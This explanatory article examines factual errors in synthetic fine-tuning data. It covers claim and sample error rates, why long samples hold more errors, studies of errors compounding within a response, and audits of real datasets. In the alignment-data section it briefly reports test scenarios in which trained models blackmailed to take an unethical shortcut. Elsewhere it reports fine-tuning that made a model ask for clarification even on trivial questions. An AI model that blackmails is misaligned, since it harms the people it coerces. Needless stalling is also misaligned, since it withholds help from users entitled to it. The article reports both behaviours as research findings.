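# Factual errors in synthetic fine-tuning data and the screening of long samples

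## Synthetic fine-tuning data and what counts as an error in it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune a model so that it answers questions instead of continuing them, or so that it acquires a specialty, a manner or a set of values. Each training example in the dataset is called a sample. It is usually a prompt with a response, but sometimes a longer conversation or a document.

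Writing fine-tuning samples by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model, called the teacher model, write them. The samples it writes are called synthetic data. Teacher models write fluently about almost any subject, but some of what they write is false, and training on it makes the model being trained more likely to produce false statements as well as true ones. Longer samples are more likely to contain a false statement and take longer to check, so some teams read their longest samples first or discard all samples above a length limit. To judge either practice, a team first has to decide what counts as an error, which depends on the purpose of the sample.

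### From question template to trained model

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, documents a small pipeline, from start to finish, for training a model to advise students on studying abroad. A program created seed prompts by filling the blanks in question templates with a random country from a list of more than 30, a degree level and a source of funding. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the teacher model, answered each question in the role of an experienced adviser and then answered follow-up questions. Hosen ran five validation scripts on the resulting 2,676 conversations, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 2,274 of them and kept the other 402 for testing.

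The scripts confirmed that the speakers alternated and that no field was empty. They also looked for duplicates and repeated answers, tallied the topics, and checked that each conversation fitted within the model's maximum length. Every conversation passed the format check, but no script compared an answer with a university's admissions page or a visa rule. The random filling could also produce nonsensical prompts for the teacher, such as one about a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School, a degree that does not exist. Hosen later checked the facts in the same conversations and found errors in a sizable share.

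Hosen's conversations are instruction data, which train a model to carry out requests. Alignment data train it how to behave, including when to refuse, how to be honest, and whose interests to weigh. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys how developers make alignment data. They generate one or more candidate responses to each prompt, have a judge score or compare them, and convert the judgments into a training signal, such as a pair of preferred and rejected responses. People used to do most of the judging, but language models now do much of it because they are cheaper and more uniform.

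### Claims and the two error rates

Suppose a prompt asks for a few words about the Eiffel Tower, and the teacher model responds: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it from wrought iron. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, when the Empire State Building overtook it. It is at its most beautiful at dusk."

A checker would split this invented response into claims, each a statement that can be checked by itself:

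| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889. | True |
| It opened for the World's Fair in Paris. | True |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | True |
| The builders used wrought iron. | True |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1930. | True |
| The Empire State Building overtook it in 1930. | False: the Chrysler Building did |

The sentence about dusk contains no factual claim because it expresses an opinion about beauty. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) count as claims only statements that evidence could show to be true or false.

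The claim error rate is the share of claims that are false or unsupported, here one in six, or 17 percent. The sample error rate is the share of samples that contain at least one such claim. This sample contains one, so it counts as flawed in full, exactly as it would if all six claims were false. Write *n* for the number of claims in a sample and *e* for the number in error. Across a dataset:

- claim error rate = (sum of *e* over all samples) ÷ (sum of *n* over all samples)
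- sample error rate = (number of samples with *e* ≥ 1) ÷ (number of samples)

The claim error rate and the sample error rate can differ widely. In a set of ten samples with six claims each, six false claims give a claim error rate of 10 percent, however they are distributed. The sample error rate is 10 percent if all six are in one sample and 60 percent if they are in six different samples. The claim error rate measures how much of what the model will train on is false, and the sample error rate gives the share of samples that need repair or removal.

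Counting by claim goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which called the unit an atomic fact and measured factual precision, or one minus the claim error rate. Min and colleagues argued against an all-or-nothing verdict because it gives zero both to a biography with two-thirds of its facts supported and to one with a tenth supported. They found even single sentences too coarse a unit, since a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They computed the precision of each response and then averaged over responses, so a short response counted as much as a long one. When lengths vary, this average can differ from the pooled rate. If one response has one false claim out of two and another has one out of 18, the pooled claim error rate is 10 percent, but the average of the two rates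 is 28 percent.

A claim error rate also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end. In their example, a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York gives two claims, but a checker could also extract the claim that California exists. Three extra true claims of that sort would lower the Eiffel Tower sample's error rate from 17 percent to 11 percent, even though the text, including its error, would be unchanged. Claim error rates from two datasets are therefore comparable only if both were split by the same procedure.

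### False, unsupported and unknown

Researchers use the word hallucination for a false statement that a model presents as fact, but they disagree about whether unsupported statements also count. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference. They label a claim "unknown" if the reference cannot settle it, and do not count it as a hallucination. Min and colleagues' annotators had no "unknown" label and marked each relevant fact as either supported or not supported by Wikipedia.

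There is good reason to count unsupported claims as errors in training data, because a sample that asserts what nobody can confirm teaches the model to do the same. But whether a claim is supported depends partly on the source. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts marked "not supported", they found that seven contradicted no single sentence in Wikipedia. The annotators had judged those seven from the page as a whole, often because it lacked something it should have mentioned. Another three were annotator mistakes. It is better to record false and unsupported claims separately and add them up afterwards.

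### Faults of form

Many defects in synthetic data are defects of form rather than fact, and a program can find them without any knowledge of the world. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes typical repairs: inserting missing speaker labels, cutting responses that ran on into the next speaker's turn, stripping opening remarks such as an announcement that a post follows, and removing near-duplicates. The paper also filtered for form by matching output lengths to those in a comparable human-written dataset, which reduced the average output from 227 to 180 tokens in one dataset and from 488 to 402 in another.

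*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds perplexity filtering to the usual stages. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a reference model, and the filter removes gibberish and broken passages by discarding text that scores too high. The sentence about the Empire State Building would pass because it is grammatical, complete, unique and plausible.

A program can sometimes detect errors of substance, but only after a person has read enough samples to notice a pattern. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual check of 150 synthetic programming tasks, in which 12.7 percent of the reference solutions and 12.7 percent of the expected test outputs were wrong. Of the wrong outputs, 94 percent were empty, and a simple rule now rejects tests with empty expected outputs.

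Some pipelines try to filter for accuracy. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used a judge model to rate each response from one to five on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and kept only those with full marks on all five. This filter is strict, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also generated the data, and a model is poorly placed to catch falsehoods it has learned as fact. A general quality score is no substitute for a factual check either. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) planted failures in synthetic data and found that a hallucination filter and a filter based on a reward model, which predicts how good a response is overall, rejected largely different samples.

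### The standard for alignment data

Alignment data mainly teaches conduct, and the facts in it are often just background. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made a dataset of "difficult advice" for its Claude models. The researchers divided Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should think and behave, into sections. Claude invented scenarios in which a user faces an ethically awkward problem, turned them into prompts and revised the prompts. It then drafted a response under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution, reread the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrote the response. Most of the improvement came from this rewrite, which reduced the trained model's rate of misbehavior from 19 percent to about 1 percent in test scenarios that offered it an unethical shortcut such as blackmail. The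 reviews in this process cover the quality of the prompt and agreement with the constitution, but none checks the text against the outside world.

One conversation that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random contains claims that a fact-checker would have to treat in different ways. The user claims to defend a power grid in the Pacific Northwest against ransomware, and asks how much of the network an automated defense should be allowed to affect without human approval. Many of the details are invented for the scenario, including a 2019 accident that cut power to 47,000 customers. The fact-checker needs to check only that the response repeats this figure correctly, which it does. The user also mentions Colonial Pipeline, a real American fuel company that suffered a ransomware attack in 2021, and the response asserts that the attackers there used a different route of attack. A fact-checker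 can learn from public records how they got into Colonial's systems, but the prompt never states how the attackers got into the invented grid, so the comparison is best marked unknown. The response's central advice, that an AI system should not be the one to pick the threshold, is a value judgment. A reviewer can check whether it agrees with the constitution, but cannot verify it as a fact.

Synthetic documents can be entirely fictional. Anthropic also trained models on synthetic stories about admirable AI systems and on imitation blog posts and papers about the constitution. For the imitation documents, Kutasov and colleagues instructed the teacher model to avoid factual detail about the outside world. They reasoned that synthetic text is liable to be inaccurate and that inaccuracies could make the trained model hallucinate. A final filter scored each document for consistency with the constitution.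 Leaving out facts is a sensible way to avoid having to check them when the document's purpose allows it.

Liu and colleagues distinguish these cases by naming the reference before judging the claim. For example, if a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a model's answer that Holmes is fictional and has no address is an error relative to the passage but correct relative to the real world.

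In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) applied such a standard on a large scale to generated documents about a made-up trading world in which clerks assign ships' crews by a written charter. A judge model passed a document only if it stated the rule correctly, covered its assigned part of the rule, contained no faulty worked reasoning, added no decision criteria of its own and read naturally by itself. Documents could include invented deadlines, logbooks and approval steps as long as these didn't affect which crew got the job. Under the charter, a crew qualifies only if it has completed fewer than three runs that week, so a document that treats a crew with exactly three as qualified is wrong, even though the crew is fictional. Separate mechanical checks screened for short documents, leftover formatting and near-duplicates.

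Some evidence supports being strict about this. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that taught models invented facts through synthetic documents, starting from poor drafts with contradictions and unfilled placeholders. Revising the drafts to agree with the written background made the models absorb the facts much better, while making the drafts more realistic mattered far less.

The pipeline in *SpecAlign* (2026) draws eight to 13 rules at a time from a written set and produces a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. In preference pairs like these, a false statement in the preferred response is an error, but one in the rejected response may be there on purpose.

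Fine-tuning data can have faults that don't appear in any single sample. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each of their examples was reasonable and would have passed a claim-by-claim check, but together the examples taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### Thousands of samples and few readers

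Teams can rarely read every sample. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one short biography. At that price, checking Hosen's 2,274 training conversations would cost about $9,000, even if each took no longer than a biography. Baines and colleagues generated 117,501 documents in the main part of their work and accepted 94,733, too many to check without software. Teams with fewer samples still read only a fraction. For *When2Call* (2025), a dataset about when a model should use software tools, researchers inspected about a tenth of the samples by hand in each round and adjusted the teacher's prompt based on what they found. In the last round, 94 percent of the answers and 82 percent of the questions met their checklist.

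A team in this position has to choose whether to read a random selection of samples, the longest ones, or those that a program has flagged. It must then decide whether to keep the thousands of unread samples, discard some by a rule such as a length limit, or reject the whole batch.

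## Why longer samples contain more errors

A long sample makes more claims than a short one, and a single false claim is enough to make it flawed. Suppose that each claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each claim is then true with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* claims in a sample are true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that the sample contains at least one error is

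1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Claim error rate (*p*) | Flawed samples, 10 claims each | Flawed samples, 60 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

A page of factual text often contains about sixty claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, counted about that many in the average biography written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, excluding the first sentence.

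When errors are rare, the sample error rate is close to *n* × *p*, so a sample twice as long is about twice as likely to be flawed. When errors are common, the rate soon approaches 100 percent as samples get longer, but the number of errors in each sample keeps growing. At a claim error rate of 5 percent, about half of all samples with 14 claims are flawed. At 1 percent, it takes about 69 claims to reach that level, and at 0.1 percent, about 693. A more accurate teacher model therefore makes longer samples safe to use, but at any fixed claim error rate above zero, a long enough sample will probably contain an error.

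Results from *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial requests, fit this account well. The paper sorted the responses of the model Kimi K3 into four equal groups by number of claims. The share of responses with at least one unconfirmed claim, meaning a false or unverifiable one, rose from 43 percent in the group with the fewest claims to 81 percent in the group with the most. The share of claims that were unconfirmed was about the same in every group, between 3.6 and 4.6 percent.

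*Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in long stories written by language models and found that the number grew roughly in proportion to length. Faster growth would have been plausible, since each new sentence can contradict any earlier one.

### Clustered errors

Errors are rarely independent. A teacher model tends to make several mistakes in a sample about a subject it handles poorly and none in a sample about one it handles well. This clustering puts the same number of false claims into fewer samples, so the sample error rate is lower than the formula gives.

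Suppose 1 percent of the claims in a dataset are false, and all the false claims are in a tenth of the samples, on subjects where the teacher gets 10 percent of its claims wrong. With 60 claims per sample, about 10 percent of samples contain an error, compared with 45 percent if errors were independent. With 10 claims per sample, 6.5 percent contain an error. Making the samples six times as long therefore increases the share with errors by only about half, whereas independent errors would increase it almost fivefold. In such a dataset, a sample's subject is a much better predictor of errors than its length.

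If every sample has *n* claims and the claim error rate is *p*, the sample error rate lies between *p* and *n* × *p*. With 60 claims per sample and a claim error rate of 1 percent, the sample error rate is between 1 and 60 percent.

Studies often find that errors cluster strongly in a minority of answers. *AgenticFinBench* tested 18 configurations of models and tools, and in each, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for between 38 and 93 percent of the unconfirmed claims. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers that three AI tools gave about supplied documents and found no errors in 28. Among the other 12, Gemini's answers averaged four errors each, NotebookLM's three and ChatGPT's 1.5.

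The choice of which errors to count can widen the gap between the two rates further. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on real user requests, gives a claim error rate of 4.5 percent for the thinking version of GPT-5, with 7.2 correct claims per response. The formula predicts errors in about 29 percent of responses. The chart gives 4.8 percent, but that figure includes only responses with a major error, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to clustering.

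Human labels show how far real answers can depart from the formula's smooth curve. For Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, experts checked 4,000 answers by a small Arabic-language model to questions on Islam, history, science and geography:

| Length of answer | Flawed answers |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 words | 20.2% |
| 6–15 words | 34.0% |
| 16–30 words | 59.3% |
| 31–60 words | 51.3% |
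| More than 60 words | 56.1% |

The error rate stops rising at around 16 to 30 words. If every claim had the same independent chance of being false, it would keep rising. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. Questions of more than 20 words led to flawed answers 78 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for questions of six to ten words. Bekhouche and colleagues conclude that length alone is not a reliable sign of an error.

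Length predicts errors better in other collections. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tended to be longer, and that simple length statistics often identified them as well as more sophisticated detectors did. But both works label whole answers, so neither can show whether longer answers contain more errors because they make more claims or because each claim is more likely to be wrong.

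### Whether the claim error rate rises too

Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of subject by asking GPT-4o to write about the same subjects at different lengths, from about 100 to about 500 words. They requested biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other things, such as the Hendra virus, then checked each claim with software that consulted Wikipedia and Google. In the biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500.

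The claim error rate therefore rose by more than half in both cases, from 5.5 to 9.5 percent in the biographies and from 1.9 to 3.1 percent in the descriptions. Part of this increase could come from checking errors, since longer texts contain more obscure details and the software may fail to find support for true ones.

Even if the measured increase in the claim error rate is real, it has a much smaller effect than the increase in the number of claims. If GPT-4o makes one claim for every ten words, a 100-word description contains 0.19 errors on average and a 500-word description contains 1.55, about eight times as many. The number of claims accounts for a factor of five, and the higher claim error rate accounts for a factor of 1.6. If errors are independent, going from 10 to 50 claims would raise the sample error rate from 17 to 62 percent even if the claim error rate stayed at 1.9 percent.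 The increase in the claim error rate to 3.1 percent would then raise the sample error rate to 79 percent.

### Three explanations for the decline

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three possible causes of the falling precision. One is error propagation, in which a false claim leads the model to make others. Zhang, Press and colleagues made the idea well known in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before doing any of the steps, then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime, then falsely claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

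When Zhang and colleagues asked about these false justifications in a separate conversation, GPT-4 identified 87 percent of its own as false and ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own, so most of the false claims were not due to a lack of knowledge. But the researchers had designed the questions to produce this behavior, and they only conjectured that it also happens in open-ended writing.

Zhao and colleagues ran two tests of whether errors in model-written biographies depend on one another. In the first, they marked each claim as one if it was unsupported and zero otherwise, then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly the value for one claim is correlated with the value for a claim a given number of places later. If errors were independent, it would be near zero. For neighboring claims, it was about 0.1 in GPT-4o's biographies and 0.18 in those of Llama-3.1-8B, a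 small open model. For claims further apart, it was close to zero.

They also planted errors by altering facts in the first sentence of a biography and having GPT-4o continue from there. In one case they changed the actor Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Across all the biographies, the alterations reduced the precision of the first sentence from 97.1 to 83.0 percent. The precision of the second sentence fell only from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, and the precision of all the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.2 percent. This is strong evidence against a general collapse in accuracy after an early mistake. But a wrong birth date is a weak test because little else in a biography depends on it, and a false profession might lead to more errors.

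Another possible cause is that the model becomes less accurate simply because more text precedes what it is writing. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write a section of varying length on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. They checked only the career section. The amount of preceding text made practically no difference at these lengths. Precision was 92.50 percent after 100 words on early life and 92.26 percent after about 400. When the first section was about personal life instead, the precision of the career section rose slightly as the first section grew.

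Zhao and colleagues call the remaining explanation facts exhaustion. In a short text, a model can keep to the facts it recalls most reliably, but in a longer one it has to add details it recalls less reliably. A 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly stated that he had been an acting chief justice. The 200-word version added the false claim that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009.

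The test compared 400 words about one part of a person's life with 400 words divided equally between two parts. Both conditions covered the same topics, but GPT-4o had to go deeper into each topic in the first. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 points higher with two topics per response. For early life and personal life, for example, it was 85.35 percent with two topics and 82.49 percent with one. A change of topic might also interrupt a run of errors, but the near-zero autocorrelation beyond neighboring claims suggests there are few long runs to interrupt.

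On this account, errors become more likely when a prompt asks for more than the teacher model knows about a subject. A 1,000-word comparison of ten famous cities could well have a lower claim error rate than a 300-word biography of a minor judge. A team that screens by length alone would review the comparison but not the biography.

This form of exhaustion requires the model to choose which facts to include. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) removed that choice by asking for five specific facts about a topic in one answer. Across 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), accuracy fell from 51.3 percent for the first fact to 30.1 percent for the fifth. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24 percent of the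 time. These effects are much larger than GPT-4o's, but the later questions may have been harder, because another model wrote all five from a Wikipedia article and may have put the most prominent facts first. The researchers also asked each question by itself, which would have let them adjust for difficulty, but their main analysis of position does not do so.

### Errors that follow errors

More recent work gives error propagation a much larger role. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models of various sizes write long factual responses and used Anthropic's Claude, with web search, to label each claim as supported or unsupported. The study then compared how often a claim was unsupported when the one before it was unsupported and when the one before it was supported. The main comparison left out responses in which every claim had the same label, to reduce the influence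 of subjects that a model knows very well or not at all. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models:

| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
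| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti concludes from the rising ratio that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, but the difference in percentage points barely changes after the second row. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, which shrinks the denominator. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because 74 percent of its claims are unsupported even after a supported one.

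A similar problem affects the paper's measure of decline within a response. Chakrabarti used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a claim is unsupported at the start of a response (*h*₀) and at the end (*h*₁), allowing for the fact that some responses are worse than others throughout. The measure, which the paper calls knowledge degradation, is the relative rise from start to end:

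(*h*₁ − *h*₀) ÷ *h*₀

In biographies, the relative rise in the rate of unsupported claims from start to end ranges from 1.6 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 230 percent for the largest. But 97 percent of the smallest model's claims are unsupported at the start, so its rate could rise by at most 3 percent in relative terms. The largest model starts at 13.8 percent, so its rate could rise by up to 625 percent.

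Multiplying the relative rise by the starting rate gives the approximate rise in percentage points. On a second benchmark, LongFact++, which covers a wide range of subjects, the figures are as follows:

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 23 |
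| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17 |

The decline in points is greatest in the middle of the range. The paper's regression slopes, which are on a scale without a ceiling, also do not increase steadily from 4 billion parameters upward.

The decline is well established, since later claims were significantly less accurate in 20 of the 22 pairings of 11 models with these two benchmarks. But by the end of a response, about 28 percent of the largest model's claims on LongFact++ are unsupported, which is still less than half the smallest model's rate at the start. These results are therefore no reason to prefer a small teacher model for long samples.

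Chakrabarti also tried to show that errors cause further errors. As each model wrote a response, the experiment compared its next-token probabilities with those of a larger model from the same family. Where the two disagreed sharply, the experiment spread the disagreement more evenly across the candidate tokens without reducing its average. With the best setting for each model, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35 to 74 percent. Making the disagreement less even had no such benefit in four of the six models. This suggests that some false claims begin with an unlucky choice of token, although the method needs a better-informed model at every step.

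A second version of the experiment is less convincing. The intervention came only between two consecutive false claims, and it prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second false claims. But these cases were selected because the second claim was false, so almost any change to the text would have made some of those claims true. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 61 to 67 percent of the second claims were still false after the intervention. By comparison, in the table of claim pairs above, only half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are unsupported.

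### What might reconcile the studies

Chakrabarti's measurements and those of Zhao and colleagues are more alike than their conclusions. For a series of zeros and ones, the autocorrelation between neighbors is approximately the difference between the two rates that Chakrabarti compares, the error rate after a false claim and the error rate after a true one. The differences of 0.20 and 0.21 in three of the four Qwen3 models are therefore close to the autocorrelation of 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. They describe their figure of 0.1 for GPT-4o as weak, but if 9.5 percent of claims are false overall, it means that the risk of error roughly doubles from a low level, from 9 percent after a true claim to about 19 percent after a false one.

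Differences in decoding, the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, do not explain the disagreement. GPT-4o always chose the most probable token, while Chakrabarti's main experiments drew tokens at random in proportion to their probability, which could have started more chains of errors. But when Chakrabarti repeated the comparison on 32 prompts, always choosing the most probable token, the ratio was still between 1.43 and 2.14, depending on the model.

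The difficulty of the subject probably explains more. If half of the responses had 20 percent false claims and the other half 60 percent, with independent errors within each response, then across all pairs of neighboring claims, the next claim would be false 50 percent of the time after a false claim and 33 percent of the time after a true one. The ratio would be 1.5, even though no error caused another. Leaving out responses whose claims are all true or all false, as Chakrabarti did, would not remove this effect. The autocorrelation is less affected, because Zhao and colleagues measured each claim against the average for its own response.

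The same reasoning explains why planted errors can be harmless while spontaneous ones are a bad sign. A spontaneous error often shows that the model has reached a topic it knows little about, so its next claim is also at risk. A planted error doesn't show this, because the model still knows as much about Harrison Ford as it did before. When a reviewer finds a false claim in a sample, the claims around it deserve a closer look, whether the false claim caused other errors or merely shares a cause with them.

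Planted errors do cause harm in some tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models convert a DNA sequence into its complement by replacing each letter according to a fixed rule. They then changed correct entries in the part already written to incorrect ones. This made the next entry less likely to be right, and errors anywhere in the preceding answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten entries. Length had a separate effect, 95 percent of which had appeared by about 67 entries. Every entry in this task is also an example of the rule, so a corrupted answer gives the model bad examples to follow, whereas a wrong date of birth gives it no false rule for the rest of a biography. The factual samples most likely to behave like the DNA task are those in which later statements build on earlier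 ones, such as a worked calculation or an argument for a stated conclusion.

Some studies find no decline in accuracy. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors toward the end of responses in WildHallucinations, a dataset built around people and things that real users had asked chatbots about. Chakrabarti found a decline in ten of 11 models on subjects from the same dataset. The choice of subjects may explain the different results. Chakrabarti used 48 subjects of middling familiarity and excluded those on which models get almost everything right or almost everything wrong, because position can make little difference there. In a mixed dataset, such subjects could hide a decline in the others.

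Conversations get longer by adding turns. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of models in multi-turn conversations, hallucinations became more frequent in later turns when the task required citations, but less frequent in coding. A team whose samples are conversations, like Hosen's advice to students, therefore can't assume that the last answer contains the most errors.

### When length should matter less

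The risk of factual error in a sample depends more on the number of claims than on the number of words. A long reflection on a moral dilemma may contain only a few claims about the outside world, and when a sample is long because the model got stuck repeating itself, the repetition adds no new claims. Imitation documents like those of Kutasov and colleagues can also be long but have few places where a factual error could occur, because they avoid outside facts.

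A teacher model that writes from supplied sources should also be less likely to run out of facts, since it can take details from the source instead of from memory. This should help only while the source has enough material. To write a 2,000-word article from a 500-word source, the model has to repeat material or invent it.

Longer responses are more likely to contain an error even when the model writes from supplied sources. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports results for RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied material. For one model with 13 billion parameters, 27 percent of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85 percent of the longest fifth. A response counts if it contains even one hallucination, so much of the increase could come from longer responses making more claims.

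The claim error rate can rise as well. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) split models' summaries of long documents into five equal parts and used software to score how well the source supported the claims in each part. For documents of about 8,000 tokens, the score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, showed no such drop at six of the eight document lengths tested. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, so the late drop is not simply a feature of how people write summaries.

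Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary grows, some models rely more on their own earlier text and less on the source. They base this on comparing attention weights in two models, which is weak evidence for a cause. The remedy they tested is useful even if this explanation is wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized a document in pieces and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth and the average of the other four shrank from 10.3 to 2.0 points. A team that needs long samples can do something similar by having the teacher write one section at a time, each from its own part of the source.

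Models also tend to make more errors when they work from longer sources. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with questions about things that were not in the documents they were given. Most models invented answers more often as the documents grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 to 70 percent, and at 200,000 tokens even the best model invented an answer about one time in ten. A short sample can therefore still have a high risk of error if the teacher had to write it from a very long source.

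## Sampling a dataset to estimate its error rate

All 2,274 of Hosen's training conversations passed the format checks. Hosen drew 40 training answers at random and had a model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family look for factual errors, comparing each disputed claim with an outside source. Eleven answers, or 27.5 percent, contained a clear error, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 43 percent. Including errors the model was less sure of, such as a wrong accreditation body, raises the count to 16 answers, or 40 percent, with an interval of 26 to 55 percent.

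The most common error was an invented detail that sounded official, such as a minimum test score, a statistic credited to a real organization, or a feature of a degree program.

Hosen counted answers, but a sample in this dataset is a whole conversation, with 2.6 answers on average. If 27.5 percent of answers are flawed and errors are independent, about 56 percent of conversations contain at least one flawed answer. The answers in a conversation share a subject, so errors probably cluster, which would put the share of flawed conversations between a quarter and a half.

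### Four errors traced to the training data

Hosen audited the data because the fine-tuned model had done badly in a test on 50 prompts. The judge gave its answer and that of the original Mistral-7B different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and the original scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these cases against official sources and found four in which the fine-tuned model stated a falsehood and the original did not. Training conversations on similar topics contained similar errors:

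| Topic | Error by the fine-tuned model | Error in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Health cover in Australia | International students can join Medicare, the public insurance scheme, after six months | They may be able to join after 12 months |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Names scholarships that do not appear to exist | Lists Brazil among the countries eligible for Commonwealth Scholarships, though it is not in the Commonwealth |
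| Undergraduate medicine at Stanford | Explains how to apply for a degree that Stanford does not offer | Gives entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, a label that came from the question template |
| Harvard Medical School | Applicants must take the GRE, a general graduate admissions test | Invents requirements for a master's degree in data science that does not exist |

The Medicare error is the closest match, since both versions wrongly assume that students qualify after living in Australia long enough. The other three matches are only the same kind of error. Oxford does offer a medical degree, under a longer name, and the Harvard errors concern different programs. The matches show that the training data contained the kind of error the model later made, but they don't prove that the data caused it. Hosen proposes a better test that compares the model's errors on prompts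 whose closest training samples are correct with its errors on prompts whose closest samples are wrong.

The 27.5 percent figure may not carry over to other datasets. Hosen generated the data in 2024 with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a weak model by current standards, and the random templates produced questions about programs that do not exist. One model judged all the answers, and no person checked its verdicts. The interval is 27 percentage points wide because the sample had only 40 answers.

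### Error rates in other synthetic datasets

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had a clinician check 60 items from an early version of a synthetic dataset for training medical models. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used automated fact-checking on 10,000 documents from each of two versions of a small generator, though these documents were for pretraining, not fine-tuning. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a check of EntiGraph, which turns a small collection of articles into a much larger body of synthetic text about them. The researchers read 150 random sentences, set aside the 53 percent that were subjective, and compared the rest with the source articles.

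| Dataset | Checker | What was counted | Number checked | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosen, strict count | Model | Answers | 40 | 27.5% | 16–43% |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues, generator trained on less text | Model | Documents | 10,000 | 15.1% | 14–16% |
| *X-Coder*, reference solutions | People | Programs | 150 | 12.7% | 8–19% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Clinician | Questions with answers | 60 | 10.0% | 5–20% |
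| Yang, Zhang and colleagues, generator trained on more text | Model | Documents | 10,000 | 8.7% | 8–9% |
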